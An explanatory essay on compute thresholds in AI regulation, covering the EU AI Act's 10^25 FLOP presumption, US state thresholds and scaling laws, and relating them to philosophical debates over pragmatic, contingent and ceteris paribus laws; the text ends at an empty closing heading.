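# Pragmatic laws, degrees of stability and compute thresholds in AI regulation

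## Compute thresholds and the relation they assume

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies to an AI model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train the model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have put such thresholds into rules for the most advanced models. These thresholds rely on the compute–capability relation, the regularity that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. This is an empirical finding about how people build AI at present, and it may weaken as their methods change. It is an open question how dependable the relation must be before a regulation can rest on it. Philosophers of science have long worked on the related problem of what separates a law of nature from a regularity that merely happens to hold.

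### The rule in Article 51

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its threshold in Article 51. The article applies to general-purpose AI models, which display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the typical example. Some of these models fall into a more strictly regulated class, those "with systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

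A model enters the stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and an annex to the Act lists the criteria. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

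The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how providers can contest the presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. With the notification, it may present benchmark results or forecasts to argue that its model, exceptionally, is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they address.

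The rule therefore allows for mistakes in both directions. Rebuttal can exempt a weak model that used a lot of compute, and designation can cover a strong model that used little. Article 51 also says that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts", a form of secondary legislation, to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware.

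The threshold has not changed so far. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to postpone deadlines for other parts of it. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which incorporates those amendments, still gave 10^25 in late November 2026. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models with fines since 2 August 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update by spring 2026, but the Commission had not committed to one.

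Part of the difficulty comes from the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission expects this level to rise over time, so the Act is using a fixed number to represent a position in a changing ranking. As developers train larger models, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP falls in the ranking, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, since they let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. Even a regulator who knew exactly how compute and capability were related would have to decide which of these changes the threshold should follow.

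American thresholds are ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used that figure for federal reporting duties until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A newer federal order sets up a voluntary scheme with no compute threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), three states now use 10^26: California, whose law is already in force, and New York and Illinois, whose laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's original bill also required more than $100 million in compute costs, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition.

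### What the operations count includes

One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a processor's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest defence of such thresholds discussed here, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a processor rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that rate, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 A100s, and in practice more, because processors do not work at their full rated speed during a training run.

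A developer can estimate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of processors, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. The other method starts from the design of the model. For many large language models,

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The factor of six is roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. One model in the European Commission's guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 after about 17 trillion tokens.

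The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, may therefore have used anything from 6.3 to 11.7 × 10^24. This error is small compared with the growth in compute for the largest training runs, which had been increasing about fourfold a year.

It is harder to decide which compute to count. The EU uses a cumulative total, which adds the compute used for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model after the main run) and for producing private synthetic data to that of the main run, known as pre-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training compute, so no such evidence supports a cumulative total, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent anyway. That percentage dates from 2024 and depends on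 how developers divide their effort between stages. The EU's count excludes the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, the technique of training one model on the outputs of another. A distilled model can therefore acquire some of its parent's ability without the compute that produced that ability being counted.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

These laws use training compute as a regulatory proxy, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of a property that is harder to measure. Speed limits work similarly, since a police officer can measure a driver's speed but not how dangerous the driving is. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and its guidelines include an example of the imperfection. They use a second, lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as an indication that a model that generates language, images or video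 is general-purpose. A system trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech meets that criterion, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose because it can do only one thing.

The main attraction of compute is that a regulator can have an estimate before training starts, whereas a benchmark score requires a model to test. Large training runs are expensive, so companies plan them in detail and can estimate the compute in advance. A rule based on compute can therefore require precautions during training, such as security against theft of the model.

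Outsiders can also check compute. Heim and Koessler point out that companies that rent out processors could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. They add that compute is hard to game. With a given method, a developer who uses less compute to stay below a threshold gets a weaker model, whereas a developer can lower a model's score on a particular test without much changing its real abilities.

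Compute also correlates with cost, which helps keep small companies and university groups outside the rule. On Heim and Koessler's rough and rather optimistic assumptions about rental prices, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and 10^26 about $70 million. As hardware gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers developers with smaller budgets. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning processors doubles every 2.1 years.

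These are good administrative reasons, but most of them apply equally well to the electricity that a training run consumes. A company can forecast its electricity use, a supplier can verify it, and it rises with the cost of the run. Compute and electricity use are suitable bases for regulating dangerous capabilities only if they are connected with those capabilities, and this is the part of the case that rests on evidence about AI.

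### From compute to risk

Heim and Koessler break the connection between compute and risk into three links. More compute goes with lower prediction error, lower prediction error goes with greater capability, and greater capability goes with greater risk. Each link has its own kind of evidence and can fail while the others hold.

The link from compute to prediction error is the best measured. Prediction error, or loss, is a score for how badly a model predicts data. For a language model it is usually calculated from the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next: the lower those probabilities, the higher the loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that relates this error to a model's size, data or training compute. For compute, the basic form is

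L(C) = E + A · C^(−a)

Here C is training compute in FLOP and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that much compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. A is a positive constant that sets the size of the excess above the floor, and a is a positive exponent that sets how quickly the excess shrinks. Researchers find E, A and a by training models with different amounts of compute and fitting a curve to the results.

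To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, let E = 1.7, A = 100 and a = 0.1. At 10^25 FLOP the excess is 100 × 10^(−2.5), or about 0.32, and the loss is 2.02. At 10^26 FLOP the excess is about 0.25 and the loss is 1.95. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the excess by about a fifth, and halving the excess takes roughly a thousand times as much compute. The curve is smooth and has no special point at 10^25 or anywhere else, so legislators need a reason other than the curve's shape for choosing a particular threshold.

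The fitted values are specific to a particular architecture, training algorithm and body of data. If a new algorithm made each operation as useful as ten old ones, developers in the example could reach a loss of 2.02 with 10^24 FLOP, and a model with that loss would no longer fall under the EU presumption. The power law might keep the same form, but the threshold would not cover the same models as before.

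Scaling laws in this sense cover only the link from compute to prediction error. In the invented example, the drop in loss from 2.02 to 1.95 means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 13 to 14 per cent. This alone does not show whether the model can now find a flaw in a piece of software. To find that out, researchers have to test models on tasks and see how the results vary with loss. Heim and Koessler report that lower loss tends to go with better results, with exceptions. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, though in some of those cases performance recovered in even larger models. On other tasks, ability seemed to increase suddenly.

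Some of the jumps come from the way people score tests. If a problem needs twenty correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time solves it in about 12 per cent of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time solves it in about 82 per cent. Steady improvement in the steps therefore looks like the sudden arrival of a skill. The jump is still real for a regulator, because many of the harms at issue also depend on getting a long series of steps right.

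The link from capability to risk depends least on the model itself. The same ability to find software flaws is more dangerous where many people want to misuse it and less dangerous where defenders use it first. A more capable model may also be more accurate and harder to trick, which lowers some risks while others grow. Heim and Koessler thought it was impossible to tell from the evidence available in 2024 which effect was larger.

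Three fairly close relations can combine into a loose one. If each of the three were a straight-line relation with a correlation of 0.8 (again an invented figure), and the scatter at each step were independent of the rest, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and conclude that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter, to pick out models for notification and testing. The test results, rather than the compute figure, should then mostly decide which protective measures a developer has to take.

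Article 51 uses compute to presume a model's capability, which requires less than using compute to measure risk directly. The presumption depends only on the links from compute to prediction error and from prediction error to capability. Together these links make up the compute–capability relation, which a legislator might hold to either of two standards. Under the invariance standard, a regulation may rest only on a relation as invariant as a law of nature, one that still holds when people deliberately change the amount of compute or the surrounding conditions. Under the bounded-reliability standard, the relation need only be accurate enough for the rule's purpose within a stated domain and period.

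## Contingent laws and Mitchell's pragmatic account

The invariance standard uses the laws of nature as its benchmark, so its meaning depends on what counts as a law. Philosophers disagree about that, and a 1990s debate about whether biology has any laws is especially relevant to compute thresholds. Many biological generalisations hold widely and support good predictions, yet depend on circumstances that could have been different. The relation between compute and capability seems to be of the same kind.

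### The traditional definition

In *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, the philosopher of biology Sandra Mitchell (2000) lists four conditions that philosophers have traditionally placed on laws. A law must be logically contingent, meaning that logic and definitions alone do not settle whether it is true. It must be universal, applying everywhere and at all times. It must be true without exception. And it must have natural necessity, holding because nature allows nothing else rather than by accident. Philosophers often write a law in the form (x)(Px → Qx), meaning that anything that is P is also Q.

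Natural necessity is on the list because accidental truths can meet the other three conditions. For example, it could be true everywhere and always that no sphere of gold is more than 100 metres across, and also that no sphere of enriched uranium is. A uranium sphere that large is impossible, because enriched uranium starts a runaway chain reaction once enough of it comes together. A gold sphere that large is possible, but neither people nor natural processes have ever gathered so much gold in one place. We can therefore conclude from the uranium statement that anyone who tried to build such a sphere would fail, even though this has never happened. Because the gold statement doesn't support the same conclusion about a gold sphere, the traditional view classes it as an accidental truth and the uranium statement as a law.

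Laws in this tradition also need little evidence. Robert Brandon's *Does Biology Have Laws?* (1997) quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued that a chemist who carefully establishes the properties of a new substance once can assume that other samples will share them. Mill thought that no number of black crows, however, would outweigh one reliable witness who had caught a grey one. Philosophers call a generalisation projectible if the observed cases give good reason to expect the same of unobserved ones. A compute threshold also relies on projection, since legislators apply a pattern from past models to models that nobody has trained yet.

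### Beatty's case against laws in biology

In *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, the philosopher John Beatty (1995) argued that biology has no laws of its own. Living things obey the laws of physics and chemistry, but he held that every distinctively biological generalisation describes a contingent outcome of evolution.

His main example is Gregor Mendel's first law. Sexual organisms carry genes in pairs and pass on one gene of each pair in every egg or sperm cell. Under Mendel's law, half of an organism's eggs or sperm carry one member of the pair and half carry the other. But genes also control the process that forms these cells. Some genes produce the 50:50 split and others produce an uneven one, and biologists know of many pairs that split unevenly in many species. The 50:50 split is common because of how evolution went, so it needs an evolutionary explanation, just as hairlessness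 in humans does.

Beatty distinguishes a weak and a strong form of contingency. Weak contingency means that the conditions that made a trait common can change, and the trait may then become rare. Strong contingency means that evolution can reach different outcomes from the same starting point, even under the same selection pressures. One reason is that mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and another is that a problem often has several equally good solutions. Orchids, for example, need insects to carry their pollen. Charles Darwin believed that orchid species descended from a common form, and he found that they had adapted different parts of the flower to entice or trap insects.

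Strong contingency also explains why it is not enough to qualify a generalisation with the circumstances that favour the trait, which is a common repair. Under Bergmann's rule, for example, the races of a warm-blooded species tend to be larger in colder climates, because a larger body loses heat more slowly. But thicker fur and burrowing also keep animals warm, so the rule has many exceptions. Beatty considers a further repair, tying the trait to the particular genes that produce it and spelling out every chemical step between the two. He accepts that this might yield a law but thinks it would be a law of chemistry, so on his account a generalisation about living things becomes secure only as it stops being distinctively biological.

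Beatty concedes that he does not know whether the generalisations of physics and chemistry are contingent too, and that contingency comes in degrees. The genetic code, for example, which nearly all life shares, probably began with a chance mutation. Changing it now would alter so many useful proteins at once that it is very unlikely to change, which is why Francis Crick called it a frozen accident.

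### Sober's reply and Mitchell's answer

Elliott Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, replied that Beatty's own argument points to laws in the background. He wrote Beatty's thesis in symbols:

I → [if P then Q]

Here I is a set of initial conditions at one time, and [if P then Q] is a generalisation that holds during some later period because of them. For Mendel's law, P is "this is a sexual organism", Q is "its genes separate 50:50", and I is the evolutionary history that produced the 50:50 split. Beatty is right that [if P then Q] depends on I. But Sober pointed to a second, longer generalisation:

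(L) If I obtains at one time, then [if P then Q] will hold thereafter.

Beatty's argument does not show that L depends on anything. Beatty holds that evolution caused the 50:50 split, and scientists normally expect a general connection behind a cause and its effect. Sober does not require laws to be empirical, so he would still count L as a law if it were a mathematical truth, as many principles of evolutionary theory are.

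Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, finds no logical error in this but thinks that the single letter I hides important differences between laws. She compares Mendel's law with Fourier's law, which describes how heat flows through a material. Fourier's law also has a background condition, that the universe has not reached the same temperature everywhere. That condition dates from the beginning of the universe and is extremely unlikely to change, so a physicist can safely ignore I. For Mendel's law, I includes many conditions. The gene for 50:50 separation had to be fitter than its rivals, other selection pressures had to leave that advantage intact, and chance, mutation and migration had to be too weak to override it. Small differences in these conditions could also have led to very different results. A biologist therefore cannot ignore I, even though Sober's formula has the same form for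 both laws.

The wording of L supports Mitchell's point. In Sober's scheme, [if P then Q] holds for a limited period, whereas in L it holds "thereafter". For L to be true, condition I would have to include whatever sustains the generalisation as well as whatever started it, and the list would grow again. L might then be a good law but still be of little help to anyone deciding whether to rely on [if P then Q] next year, because they would need to know whether condition I still holds.

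### Laws judged by what they do

Mitchell describes three strategies for deciding whether a science has laws. In the normative strategy, philosophers start from a definition and check each candidate against it, as Beatty does. In the paradigmatic strategy, they start from accepted examples, usually from physics, and look for generalisations that resemble them. This leaves open what makes the accepted examples laws. Mitchell favours the pragmatic strategy, which starts from what scientists use laws for. A pragmatic law is a generalisation that supports prediction, explanation and intervention, whether or not it is universal.

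This turns a yes-or-no question into several questions of degree. Two of Mitchell's dimensions describe the world itself. Stability is how far the background conditions of a generalisation persist across time, place and circumstance. Strength is how tightly P fixes Q, from a weak probability up to certainty. The second law of thermodynamics, that the disorder of a closed system does not decrease, is highly stable but slightly short of full strength, because there is a negligible chance that molecules will arrange themselves in a more orderly way. A generalisation can also be strong but unstable. Suppose every coin in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's pocket is copper. While this lasts, being in the pocket guarantees being copper, but adding a quarter would make the generalisation false.

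Mitchell places generalisations from physics, biology and everyday life on a "continuum of contingency", which includes the following, from the most stable conditions to the least:

| Generalisation | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Conservation of mass-energy | Extremely stable features of the universe |
| Conservation of mass | Energies too low to turn matter into energy; it fails in nuclear reactions |
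| Second law of thermodynamics | A very large number of molecules behaving in the most probable way |
| No uranium-235 sphere over 100 metres | How particles of uranium interact |
| Galileo's law of free fall, with the earth's actual rate of acceleration | The mass of the earth |
| No gold sphere over 100 metres | How stars and planets formed, and how much gold they gathered in one place |
| Mendel's laws | A particular evolutionary history and the advantages it favoured |
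| All the coins in Goodman's pocket are copper | What Goodman happened to put there |

Mitchell places the gold and uranium statements close together, although the difference between them was the reason for requiring natural necessity. She argues that the gold statement is far from a mere accident like the coins, since it follows from how the elements formed. Her case that the uranium statement is also contingent is weaker. She relies on an analogy with the light that excited atoms give off. Physicists had regarded this emission as an inherent property of matter until experimenters found that they could almost eliminate it by placing the atom in a suitable cavity. The example shows that an apparent necessity can depend on an unnoticed background condition, but not that every necessity does. A defender of the traditional view could still say that a large uranium sphere would require different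 physics and a large gold sphere only a different history. Mitchell's main claim survives this objection, because most scientific generalisations fall between the extremes, and a simple division into laws and accidents would put Mendel's law in the same class as Goodman's coins.

Her other dimensions concern how people represent the world. Abstraction is how much detail a generalisation leaves out. Someone studying tides can treat all water as the same, whereas a chemist using magnetic resonance has to distinguish ordinary hydrogen from deuterium, its heavier form. Simplicity matters because a rough rule is often good enough. Navigators, for example, can use the ancient model in which the stars circle the earth. Manageability is whether people can do the calculations. Many equations were unmanageable before fast computers. In the 1997 paper Mitchell also includes accuracy, which she ties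 to the goal of the person using the generalisation. Someone who wants to kill an insect pest may only need to know that a chemical kills it, but someone who wants to raise the fertility of bees may need to know in detail how their bodies work.

### What each new application requires

Mitchell's most useful conclusion for someone who has to act on a generalisation is that the less stable its background conditions are, the more information about those conditions the user needs for each new application. Ideally, scientists could establish a relation once and then apply it anywhere without returning to the evidence, but hardly any relation allows this.

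A person who drops a stone does not check the mass of the earth first, but a biologist who applies Mendel's law to a new species has to check whether the species carries genes that bias the split, as house mice do. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, is an intermediate case from physics. It applies only when the forces between molecules are almost negligible, so a laboratory worker has to judge whether they are for a particular gas at a particular temperature and pressure.

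Goodman's coins are the limiting case. To know whether the generalisation still applies, one would have to look in the pocket, and anyone who has looked no longer needs the generalisation. This suggests that a regulatory proxy is worth having only while checking its background conditions is easier than measuring the property the regulator cares about. Mitchell does not state this test, but it fits her account.

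Brandon describes how the same difference affects scientists' daily work. Physicists who have accurately measured a fundamental constant do not need to measure it again. Evolutionary biologists have to keep measuring the strength of natural selection, the mutation rate and the migration rate, because these vary between populations and environments. They might learn from three years of fieldwork that the surroundings of one plant population favour sexual over asexual reproduction, but they can only learn how far that finding extends by doing more fieldwork.

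### Compute and capability on Mitchell's dimensions

Mitchell's examples come from the natural sciences, but her dimensions fit the compute–capability relation well. As an exercise, take the presumption in Article 51 of the EU's AI Act and write it in Sober's form:

- P: a developer has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP.
- Q: the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
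- I: developers divide their compute sensibly between the size of the model and the amount of data; they have enough good data; their training methods are about as efficient as those of their leading competitors; and the largest training runs are not far above 10^25 FLOP.

The last item in I is the least stable. Compute for the largest runs is growing fourfold a year, so a model trained with as much compute as the largest run in one year would have a sixty-fourth of the compute of the largest run three years later. P would still be true of it, but Q probably would not, even if the underlying connection between compute and capability had not changed.

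A comparative version of the generalisation is that a model trained with much more compute than another is the more capable of the two. This version requires the two developers to use similar methods and data of similar quality, but it does not depend on how large the largest runs have become, so it is more stable than the presumption that legislators built on it. Evidence that compute and capability have been correlated for years supports the comparative version directly, but it supports the fixed figure of 10^25 only with further evidence about where the most advanced models now stand.

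The EU presumption also covers only models above the threshold. By sparing models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, legislators rely on a different generalisation, that a model below the threshold will not be among the most advanced. Beatty's strong contingency threatens this generalisation. If several methods lead to the same capability, as several kinds of flower lead to pollination, some of them may need much less compute. Distillation is an obvious candidate. A model that reaches the top level with less compute than the threshold is consistent with [if P then Q] but is a counterexample to its converse.

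The presumption's strength is probabilistic. P makes Q likely at best, because a developer can waste a large amount of compute through poor data or a badly designed model. Compute does very well on the remaining dimensions. A total in FLOP is a single number that companies can calculate in advance, and it leaves out the design of the model, the training data and the algorithm. The drawback of this simplicity is that whatever legislators leave out of P becomes a background condition in I, which somebody has to keep checking.

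The presumption belongs somewhere below Mendel's laws on Mitchell's continuum, since evolution usually takes many generations to change how a species reproduces and engineers can change how they train models within a year. It belongs well above Goodman's coins, because extra compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, while being in a pocket doesn't make a coin copper. By Mitchell's rule about evidence, people need fresh information nearly every time they use a relation at this point on the continuum. The AI Act's procedures for rebutting the presumption and amending the threshold could supply it. On this view, the threshold is usable partly because of these procedures, and it would gradually lose its justification if nobody updated it.

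### A comparison with Kleiber's law

Biology has scaling laws of its own, and Mitchell mentions one that resembles the scaling laws of AI. Under Kleiber's law, an animal's metabolism, the rate at which it uses energy, rises in proportion to its body mass raised to the power of 3/4:

B = k · M^(3/4)

Here B is metabolic rate, M is body mass and k is a constant that researchers fit to measurements. An animal with 16 times the mass of another has about 8 times its metabolic rate, so it uses half as much energy per kilogram. Anya Plutynski's *Sometimes You Ride the Pegasus, Sometimes You Take the Road*, a sympathetic assessment of Mitchell's work, lists the law among the contingent generalisations that biologists use to predict and explain when other things are equal.

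Body mass is a good proxy for energy use among mammals. But a reptile uses far less energy than a mammal of the same mass, so k is much smaller for reptiles. A zookeeper who set crocodiles' rations using the curve for mammals would badly overfeed them, even if the exponent were right. A new training algorithm can shift an AI scaling law in much the same way.

The two cases differ in how quickly the background conditions change. The zookeeper can learn once that reptiles need a separate curve and rely on that for the rest of their career, whereas a regulator may face a new kind of model every few years. A power law that fits data over a very wide range is impressive in both fields, but the fit is evidence only about the conditions under which researchers collected the data, not about how long those conditions will last.

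### Is a pragmatic law still a law?

One objection to Mitchell is that she has changed the meaning of "law". Brandon agrees with her that biological generalisations can explain and that they have a kind of necessity within a limited range, but he would keep the word for the traditional concept. He argues that if philosophers called every useful regularity a law, they could no longer explain the differences between experiments in physics and biology by saying that many physicists look for laws while many biologists investigate contingent regularities. They would also blur the difference between regularities that evolution produced and the mathematical truths that biologists use alongside them.

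Mitchell has a good answer to the first of these points. Her dimensions are meant to show how generalisations differ, not just to extend the label "law" to more of them, and "less stable" is more informative than "not a law". The point about mathematics is harder for her to answer. Plutynski discusses the Hardy–Weinberg principle, a theorem about how common different genes would be in an idealised, infinitely large population. Biologists use it as a baseline for detecting natural selection and other influences. It is important in explanation, but Plutynski finds it unclear where such a theorem would go on a scale of stability.

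Other critics doubt that the word "law" is worth defending. Jim Woodward, in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, argues that explanatory generalisations need a property he calls invariance but few of the other traditional marks of a law, so there is "little motivation" to call them laws. Jani Raerinne (2013), in *Stability and lawlikeness*, reviews several attempts to redefine laws, including Mitchell's, and concludes that they do not show that biological regularities are lawlike, partly because the new definitions are difficult to apply to biology.

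Bert Leuridan (2010), in *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?*, defends Mitchell's use of "law" because scientists use the word the same way. William Bateson, who championed Mendel's work around 1900, spoke of laws of heredity while knowing that they had exceptions. Leuridan says he would give up the word but doubts this would help. H.K. Andersen, in *Every View is a View From Somewhere*, offers a more substantial reason to keep it. Scientists use even narrow generalisations to state what can and cannot happen, as well as what does. A model of a protein may allow two or three ways of folding and exclude all others. Andersen thinks that marking such limits is a large part of what laws are for, and that a generalisation can do this without covering the whole universe.

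For regulation, whether we call a relation a "law" matters less than using the word consistently. The invariance standard is demanding if "law" has its traditional sense, but almost any dependable relation would meet it in Mitchell's sense. Anyone who argues that a regulation needs a lawlike relation therefore has to state how stable and how strong the relation must be.

### Where to draw the line

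Mitchell sets no minimum level of stability or strength for a generalisation to be good enough. Leuridan makes this explicit by counting a regularity as pragmatic if it has some degree of each. Andersen goes further and denies that a stronger generalisation is any more of a law than a weaker one. A critic could reasonably ask what the account rules out.

Leuridan replies with examples from medicine, taken from the statistician Austin Bradford Hill. During the London cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow compared the customers of two water companies. There were 71 deaths per 10,000 houses among those who received polluted water, and 5 per 10,000 among those whose water was free of sewage. The relation was weak in Mitchell's sense, because the great majority of houses with polluted water had no death, but it was still an excellent reason to clean the water. Hill's other example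 is a relation that does not carry over to new circumstances. Arsenic causes skin cancer in humans. When Hill wrote in 1965, researchers had never demonstrated this effect in another animal, but that did not matter for a rule about human workers.

These examples answer the charge that weak or unstable relations are useless. They also show that the cut-off has to be based on something other than Mitchell's two dimensions. Snow's relation was good enough because cholera kills, clean water harms nobody and the risk was 14 times as high in one group as in the other. The same low probability would be a poor reason to demolish the houses. A regulator who wants a cut-off for compute likewise has to start with what the rule does to the models above it and how much harm a missed model could cause. The lack of a numerical cut-off is therefore less of a defect than it seems, since no single number could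 suit every purpose. But without one, calling the compute–capability relation a pragmatic law does nothing to justify a particular threshold.

Plutynski raises a more serious difficulty: Mitchell tells people to gather more information when the background conditions are unstable, but often nobody knows what all the conditions are. In Plutynski's example, chemotherapy tends to fail sooner in patients with larger tumours because a tumour with more cells has had more opportunities for a mutation that resists the drug. The model behind this explanation assumes that all the cells divide at the same rate, which is false but apparently close enough to the truth for this use. Doctors learn by following patients that such an assumption is good enough, and they may not find out which further conditions matter until a prediction fails. The list of conditions for the compute presumption may be incomplete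 in the same way. Someone writing it before distillation was widespread could easily have left out the condition that developers do not get capability from another company's model.

Leuridan finds one gap in Mitchell's account. Her dimensions do not distinguish causal relations from non-causal ones, which can also be stable and strong. The electricity that a training run consumes might track capability about as reliably as compute does. Yet a developer that switched to more efficient processors would use less electricity without weakening its model. To fill the gap, Leuridan borrows Woodward's idea of invariance and counts a pragmatic law as causal if it still holds under at least some deliberate changes to its first term.

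Whether a regulator needs a causal relation depends on the type of rule. Leuridan notes that policymakers can sometimes rely on a non-causal relation, provided that they use it to select cases rather than to manipulate an outcome. Similarly, a regulator can use a proxy for screening or for control. In screening, the regulator uses the proxy to pick out cases for scrutiny, and electricity could serve that purpose for as long as it tracked capability. In control, the regulator restricts the proxy to change the property behind it. For example, a cap on training compute would work only if training with less compute resulted in less capable models.

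## Ceteris paribus laws and what "other things equal" must specify

People often add the phrase "ceteris paribus", Latin for "other things being equal", to a generalisation instead of listing its background conditions. Writers on economics have used the phrase since at least 1295, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011). A ceteris paribus law is a generalisation that holds only with such a proviso. The relation between compute and capability has exceptions, so it needs a proviso too. Philosophers disagree about whether a claim with such a proviso has any definite content.

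### False or empty

*Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts, 1999) takes as its example the claim that the price of a product rises when demand increases and supply stays constant. The claim is false as it stands, because sellers may not know that demand has risen, buyers may behave irrationally, or a natural disaster may disrupt the market. An economist could write these exceptions into the claim but could never be sure of having found them all. The alternative is to add "unless something interferes". But if anything that keeps the price down counts as interference, the claim only means that the price will rise unless it doesn't. The philosopher Marc Lange stated the general problem in 1993, which is that adding an open-ended proviso to a false generalisation makes it empty.

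The same dilemma applies to the compute–capability relation. A model trained with more compute is not always more capable. If we add "unless something interferes" without specifying what counts as interference, we can explain away every weak model trained with a large amount of compute. No result could then count against the relation, and a regulator could use it to defend any threshold.

Some provisos are harmless because people can replace them with a condition they already know. A metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in its temperature, unless someone is hammering on its ends, a rigid case encloses it, and so on. In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) point out that physicists can cover the whole list by requiring no external stress on the bar, and they attribute the vague version to laziness. "Birds can fly" is a harder case, since no single quantity covers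 everything that might keep a bird on the ground. The relation between compute and capability is closer to this harder case, because nobody has found one measurable quantity that covers all the ways a developer can get unusually much or little capability out of a given amount of compute.

### Explaining the exceptions

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed in 1995 that a proviso is like a cheque, because anyone who asserts the law promises to explain each exception by some factor for which there is independent evidence. Suppose the law is that a thread breaks, other things equal, when it carries more than a certain weight, and one overloaded thread holds. If a magnet above the thread is supporting the weight, we can confirm this by holding a piece of iron near it, and the exception does not count against the law. If our only evidence for a magnet is that the thread did not break, the promise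 has not been kept. Pietroski and Rey also require that the law itself help to explain something.

Earman and Roberts object that absurd claims pass this test, such as "other things equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity". A rubber ball does not conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains other facts about it, such as how it responds to heat. Every exception therefore has an independent explanation, so the claim passes even though being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity.

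One could similarly claim that, "other things equal, a model is highly capable if its training began on a Tuesday". Every weak model whose training began on a Tuesday will have some explanation for its weakness, such as poor data or too few parameters. Being able to explain away exceptions is therefore no evidence that compute matters, and a regulator needs separate evidence. Pietroski and Rey's requirement is still a sensible minimum. An official who excuses a weak model above the threshold should be able to point to a cause that an inspector could find without looking at the model's test scores.

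### Shielded arrangements

Nancy Cartwright (1999), in *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, argues that regularities come from parts with stable capacities, working in a fixed arrangement and a stable enough environment. She calls this a nomological machine ("nomological" means "to do with laws"). A capacity is what a thing can contribute, such as the sun's power to attract other bodies, and the same capacity leads to different behaviour in different arrangements.

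Her main example is Johannes Kepler's finding that Mars moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The parts of the machine are the sun, with mass M, and a planet, with mass m, at a distance r from each other. The force of attraction between them is

F = G · m · M / r²

where G is a constant. Isaac Newton showed that this force can produce an elliptical orbit, but only if the pair is shielded, with no third massive body or other influence disturbing it. The real planets also pull on one another. As Lipton, in *All Else Being Equal*, points out, no planet actually moves in an ellipse. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers suspected an unknown planet and discovered Neptune. On Cartwright's view, they had corrected their description of the machine's shielding.

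Cartwright also claims that real situations can contain influences that no theory covers. Cartwright and Merlussi (2016), in *Are laws of nature consistent with contingency?*, describe someone using a magnet to lift the back of an earring out of the debris between two floorboards. Physics has rules for the pull of the magnet and of the earth, but none for "debris", and there may be no other description of the debris that brings it under a rule. Earman and Roberts object that if unlisted influences can always intervene, any outcome is compatible with any claim about capacities, so nobody could test such a claim or use it to predict anything.

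The history of astronomy suggests that this goes too far as a description of practice. Astronomers also tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, Vulcan. They never found it, and Albert Einstein's theory of gravity later accounted for the orbit without it. Because astronomers could search for both planets, the appeal to an outside influence could turn out to be wrong.

### Doing without such laws

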